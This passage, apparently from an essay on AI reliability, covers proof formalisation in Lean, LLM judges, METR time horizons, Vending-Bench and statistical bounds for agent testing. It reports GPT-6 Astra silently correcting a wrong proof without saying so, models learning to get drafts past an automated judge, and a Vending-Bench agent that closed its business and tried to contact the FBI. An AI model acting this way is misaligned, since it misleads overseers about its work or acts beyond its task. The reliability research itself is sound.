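Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a related gap between written proofs and their Lean versions. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a polynomial and a wrong proof of it, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

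They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function where the Lean code needs five. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem, but it does not verify the estimate as written in the paper.

Larger translations can fail more badly. One milestone Hales lists is a Meta project that translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books, for which Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were done. He could not find one of these statements without a fatal error, even though Lean had accepted all the code.

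### Essays, plans and conversations

To certify an essay as Lean certifies a theorem, someone would first have to define coherence in a formal language. Simple definitions reject some coherent texts and accept some incoherent ones. A rule that no two sentences may contradict each other would reject a novel whose narrator lies, and it would accept one sentence repeated forever. A rule that each sentence must relate to the one before would accept a text that drifts in small steps from tax law to zoology. One can add conditions, but readers disagree about which ones to include, and they want different things from a eulogy and a user manual.

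Plans and conversations bring further difficulties. A program can check that a plan's tasks are in a possible order and fit the budget, but whether the plan will work depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a supplier delivers. In a conversation, the user may change the goal halfway through, so a reply that would have been off topic earlier may now be right.

Some parts of coherence have exact definitions. A novelist could keep a formal record of birthdays and journeys, and a program could reject any chapter in which a character is in two places at once. But a person or a program has to translate each chapter into that record, and a mistake in the translation would go unnoticed.

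Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always translate faithfully, even for mathematical text. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number for which some equation has no solution, and then does simple algebra with 1/(n + 1). If the equation has a solution for every whole number, n doesn't exist and the passage is meaningless. A Lean translation can still compile, because one of Lean's standard functions returns 0 when there is no smallest number. An algorithm that translated such passages faithfully would have to decide whether n exists, which no algorithm can do in general. The theorem is about the worst case, and people settle most ambiguities in ordinary writing without trouble. Still, it rules out a universal program that certifies translations as Lean certifies proofs.

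The usual substitute for a formal specification is a score from another language model. Such a score can replace a human reader when a developer wants to compare thousands of drafts or catch obvious faults. But the models that give these scores can disagree widely, as the two that rated Du and Tanaka-Ishii's texts did.

A judge's mistakes also matter more as a system produces more drafts. Suppose one draft in a thousand is good, and the judge accepts every good draft and 1% of the bad ones. Out of a million drafts, it accepts 1,000 good ones and 9,990 bad ones, so about 91% of the accepted drafts are bad. The problem gets worse if the model learns to get drafts past the judge, because its bad drafts come to resemble the ones the judge wrongly accepts. A sound proof checker accepts no false proofs, so every proof it accepts is correct even if only one attempt in a million is valid.

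Another model is more useful for finding particular faults than for approving a whole text. After Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it took less than three and a half minutes to point out the mismatch between four and five derivatives. They then traced the mismatch through the Lean code themselves. Similarly, if a model reports that a character in a novel is 40 in chapter 3 and 35 in chapter 9, which is set a year later, a reader only has to check two passages. To confirm that the novel has no such mistakes, the reader would have to go through the whole book.

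## What tests of long-running agents can establish

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. Few of its tasks have a specification that a proof checker could use, so developers run it on sample tasks and count how often it fails. These counts are good evidence about runs like the tested ones, but much weaker evidence about runs ten times as long or about failures rarer than one in a few thousand.

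### Time horizons

The best-known counts come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it. Each agent makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With the logarithm of the task's length as the input, the curve is

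chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, which is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to the METR figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve that gives these two figures would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute. If the hazard were constant, the 50% figure would instead imply a 99% horizon of about two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

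The measurements became less certain as models improved. In February 2026 METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 14.5 hours, and an 80% chance on tasks that take them about one hour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March the 50% estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks at that point took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

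*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably the 50% horizon. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is similar to that of GPT-5 or Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be between three and seven hours.

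A horizon of a week measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can work coherently. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. The horizon is not a number of steps either, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 systems on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes a steady doubling time in the past a weak basis for predicting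 the next doubling.

METR's original tasks also have answers that a program can check. The November update includes tasks that need judgment, and the models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

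*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. Naam compares his own extrapolation of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. He extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares figures for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

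Those ratios are large, but an 80% threshold is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam also reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure rather than measuring it. His comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a benchmark horizon will hold for office work.

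### A simulated business

A long simulation tests endurance more directly. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices. Each task is simple, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the same job. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In one failed run, the model believed a delivery had arrived before it had, could not restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime.

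Every model that Backlund and Petersson tested had some runs like this, and the models rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so running out of memory does not seem to explain them. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so these profits are out of date. The spread between runs is the more lasting lesson, because testers could not tell from an average of $2,218 that one run in five lost money.

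### Succeeding every time

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread for 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, the general-assistant test, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load.

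Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time. In five independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 99.97%, but it succeeds all five times with probability only 33%. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average over tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

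Every model showed only modest consistency. Overall reliability, which combines consistency with resistance to disturbances and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, improved moderately on τ-bench over 24 months and barely on GAIA. The agents coped well when the test deliberately made tools fail, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. The Princeton team's online *Key Findings* adds that models have become better at stating how likely they are to succeed overall, but not reliably better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

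The consistency score can be misleading, because an agent that fails a task all five times also scores 1. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task, but some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time. High accuracy also guarantees a high consistency score. If average accuracy reaches 98%, average consistency cannot be below 0.92.

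Even a very accurate agent can fail when it has to be right every time. If it succeeds on 97% of tries and its failures are independent, it succeeds five times in a row only 86% of the time.

Real failures are usually a mixture of independent slips and fixed weaknesses. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying or voting can help with the mixed third, but not with tasks where every attempt fails. MAKER's voting would likewise have failed on any move the model consistently got wrong.

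### A sharp boundary

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies how agents fail as they have more to keep track of. In the main task, an agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots in a required order. State size is the number of rooms, containers and items to track, and state dependency is the number of conditions linking each subgoal to the current situation. The agent writes down its picture of the world after every step, while a simulator records the true state, so one can compare the two throughout the run.

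The agent ran 100 times at each of 16 combinations of state size and dependency, with at most 40 steps per run. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, it always succeeded at a state size of 5 and always failed at 20 or more. A finer scan put the boundary between success and failure at about 14. In two other tasks, navigating rooms and chaining tools, the boundaries had different shapes, but success also fell to zero.

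In most failed runs near the boundary, the agent's picture of the world became inaccurate before the agent took an invalid action. Song and Cai recorded when agreement between this picture and the true state, averaged over a few consecutive steps, fell below one half. This happened before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of failed runs, and at the same step in nearly all the others. The median lead was two steps. For Haiku in the main task, agreement was 84% three steps before the first invalid action, then 68%, 51%, and finally 39% at the action itself.

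A harness could use this signal to stop the agent, but only if it has access to the true state, as the simulator does. A harness with that access could often more simply give the agent the correct state at every step, as the reminders did in Serval's ledger experiment.

Song and Cai argue that gradual accumulation of errors would make success decline smoothly, and that a sharp drop therefore suggests a limit on how much state the agent can hold. This doesn't follow if the task needs many correct steps in a row, because a modest decline in accuracy per step can then sharply reduce the success rate. If accuracy per step falls from 99.9% to 99% and then to 95%, the chance of getting 40 steps right falls from 96% to 67% and then to 13%.

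They also chose the main task after a pilot in which success had to fall by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings, which favours tasks where performance drops sharply. Their estimates don't fit well with their claim that stronger models reach the boundary later. GPT-4o-mini reached it at a state size of 18.9, while the larger GPT-4o reached it at 15.6. All the tested models are well behind current ones, which may have boundaries at far larger state sizes.

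Whatever causes the cliff, it makes extrapolation unsafe. Suppose an agent like the one based on Haiku has to track one more item for every 100 steps it works. After 500 steps it tracks 5 items, and after 2,000 steps it tracks 20. A tester could run it for 500 steps ten thousand times without seeing a failure, and the agent would still fail every run of 2,000 steps. The shorter runs would not even show a downward trend to extrapolate. (Song and Cai varied the size of the state rather than the length of the run in their main experiment, so this applies only to work that accumulates things to remember. Most long projects do.)

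Some abilities decline more gradually. *NarrativeWorldBench* (Mann, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write a later episode of an audio drama, given the early episodes and a plan for the later one. GPT-5's score for matching the expected plot events fell from 0.93 when the target was 10 episodes ahead to 0.81 at 50 and 0.73 at 200. Someone who had seen only the first few scores could have predicted the rest fairly well. But the models skipped the episodes in between, so they never had to build on 200 episodes of their own writing.

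### What clean runs can prove

Suppose a tester carries out n independent runs and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is often called the rule of three. Three hundred runs without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1%, three thousand bound it at 0.1%, and about three million bound it at one in a million. (The figure of 3.7 million for Serval's ledger test comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% on each side.) If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, so the tester needs 4.7 million runs in total to reach one in a million.

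If each run lasts an hour, three million runs take 342 years of machine time, or 12.5 days on 10,000 machines in parallel. A large company could afford that for one agent. It would have to repeat the runs after changing the model, the harness or the kind of work, because the old runs tested a different system.

Testing week-long runs would take 168 times as much machine time as testing the same number of hour-long runs. Shorter tests can bound the risk of a longer run if its later steps are no riskier than the ones tested. If n runs of 1,000 steps are all clean, the average hazard per step over those steps is at most 3/(1,000n), and under that assumption a run of 10,000 steps would fail with probability at most about 30/n. A boundary like Song and Cai's would violate the assumption, because the risk would rise after the tested steps.

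The same arithmetic applies to aviation safety. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by the rule of three would take about 342,000 years of flying without such a failure. Safety engineers therefore also rely on knowledge of how the system works, including models of how each part can fail and requirements for predictable software. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge of how a large language model works internally.

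The other weak point is the assumption that runs are independent. Suppose the 300 clean runs consist of 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks, and the task almost entirely determines whether a run fails. The tester then has only about 10 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate for new tasks is 26% rather than 1%. GPT-5's results are close to this case, because it always passed or always failed many of the tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would give a more precise failure rate for those tasks but little information about others.

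### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction turns a set of checked examples into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their program splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those that score below a threshold set using the checked examples.

Suppose people have checked 99 answers. For each one, the program finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. It then sorts the 99 thresholds. A new answer has its own lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Using the 90th of the 99 sorted thresholds therefore makes the new answer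 free of false claims at least 90% of the time.

The proof does not depend on how the model works or how good its confidence scores are. If the scores are poor, the program only has to delete more. In their tests, Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee that 80% to 90% of answers were correct while keeping most of the original text.

Guaranteeing a very low error rate requires many checked examples. With 99 examples, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1%, and guaranteeing a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. With too few examples for the target rate, the only threshold that meets the guarantee is one that deletes everything.

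The new case must also resemble the old ones to have an equal chance of taking any place in the order. If the new questions are harder, the true error rate can be higher than the guarantee allows. The difference between two sources can be measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under one source and its probability under the other. If the old and new cases come from sources at a distance of 0.1, a 90% guarantee may fall to 80%.

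Steps within one run violate the condition more severely, because step 500 has the 499 earlier steps in its context and so isn't interchangeable with step 1. A developer can avoid this by treating each complete run as one example. The guarantee then covers whole runs of the tested length, but each example takes much more work to check. An agent that acts on the filtered answers also changes the situations it meets later, which may make the original examples unrepresentative.

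### Bounds that survive peeking

The rule of three assumes that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. But a team that sees a failure at run 250 may keep testing until the results look good again, and each extra check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. Anytime-valid methods account for the repeated checks, so the tester can look at the results after every run and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

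One way to build such a method is as a bet against the claim that the agent fails at least 1% of the time. The tester starts with an account of 1. After a clean run, the program multiplies the account by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After a failed run, it multiplies the account by 0.1. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the account has no tendency to grow. With a higher failure rate, it tends to shrink. A theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then limits the chance that the account ever reaches 20 to one in 20, however long the testing continues. When it does reach 20, the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

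An agent with no failures passes the test after 332 runs, compared with 299 under a plan fixed in advance. This small increase lets the tester check the results at any time. Each failure adds about 254 clean runs to the number needed, but the earlier results still count.

The runs don't have to be independent, as long as each run, given everything that happened before it, would have at least a 1% chance of failure if the claim were true. But this weakens the conclusion. Reaching 20 is evidence against the claim that every run carried a risk of at least 1%, so some runs may still have been riskier. If a supplier changes its website the next day and the agent starts failing, the evidence from before the change remains in the account. The method can be used to keep checking an agent in use, but it can't be used to predict whether conditions will stay the same.

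### Surviving crashes

A long run can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a server that restarts or a network call that never returns. If a machine crashes at random about once a week, a job that needs three uninterrupted weeks has only a 5% chance of finishing. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a way to protect a run against such failures. The software that runs the agent records the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a crash, it restarts the program, skips the completed steps and rebuilds the agent's state from the record.

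Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the machine crashes in the second week, the agent resumes with the approved quote and the order already in its record.

A crash between placing an order and recording it is harder to handle. The restarted program's record doesn't show whether the supplier received the order, and if the program resends it, it may buy the parts twice. The usual solution is to attach a unique number to each order so that the supplier's system can recognise a repeat, but the supplier has to support this.

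Durable execution can guarantee recovery if the record survives, the program follows the same path when it replays the record, and repeating an action does no harm. These are conditions on ordinary software, and engineers can check them or even prove that they hold.

The guarantee covers the agent's state even if that state is wrong. If the model misread a quote and ordered 10,000 parts instead of 100, the record preserves the mistake and a restart restores it. In Dijkstra's terms, the state restored after a crash need not be legitimate. Prakash separates durability from correctness for this reason, and also discusses how the world can change while an agent waits. A quote that was the cheapest on Monday may be out of date by the time a manager approves it.

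### How rare is rare enough?

For most uses, a low measured failure rate is enough. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of its tasks, somebody notices each time, and repeating the task costs $5. The failures then add an average of about 10 cents per task, so a proof that they never happen would be worth very little. People also rely on colleagues, suppliers and software without proofs, by checking important work and correcting mistakes.

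Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. A programmer reviews an assistant's code before using it, which helps explain why coding assistants spread widely while they were still unreliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but would be unacceptable if it issued refunds without review. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in their customer-service tests.

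The argument for measured reliability is weakest when a few failures cause most of the damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as common among agents, whose failures are mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose one run in a thousand causes $100 of damage and one in a million causes $10 million. On average, the frequent failure costs 10 cents per run and the rare one costs $10. A tester who does 3,000 runs will probably see the frequent failure a few times but has only a 0.3% chance of seeing the rare one, which accounts for 99% of the expected cost.

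An agent that fails once in a million runs will still fail about once a day if it handles a million runs a day. The failures may also happen together, because every copy uses the same model and may react to an unusual situation in the same way. A large group of people would be unlikely to all make the same mistake at once.
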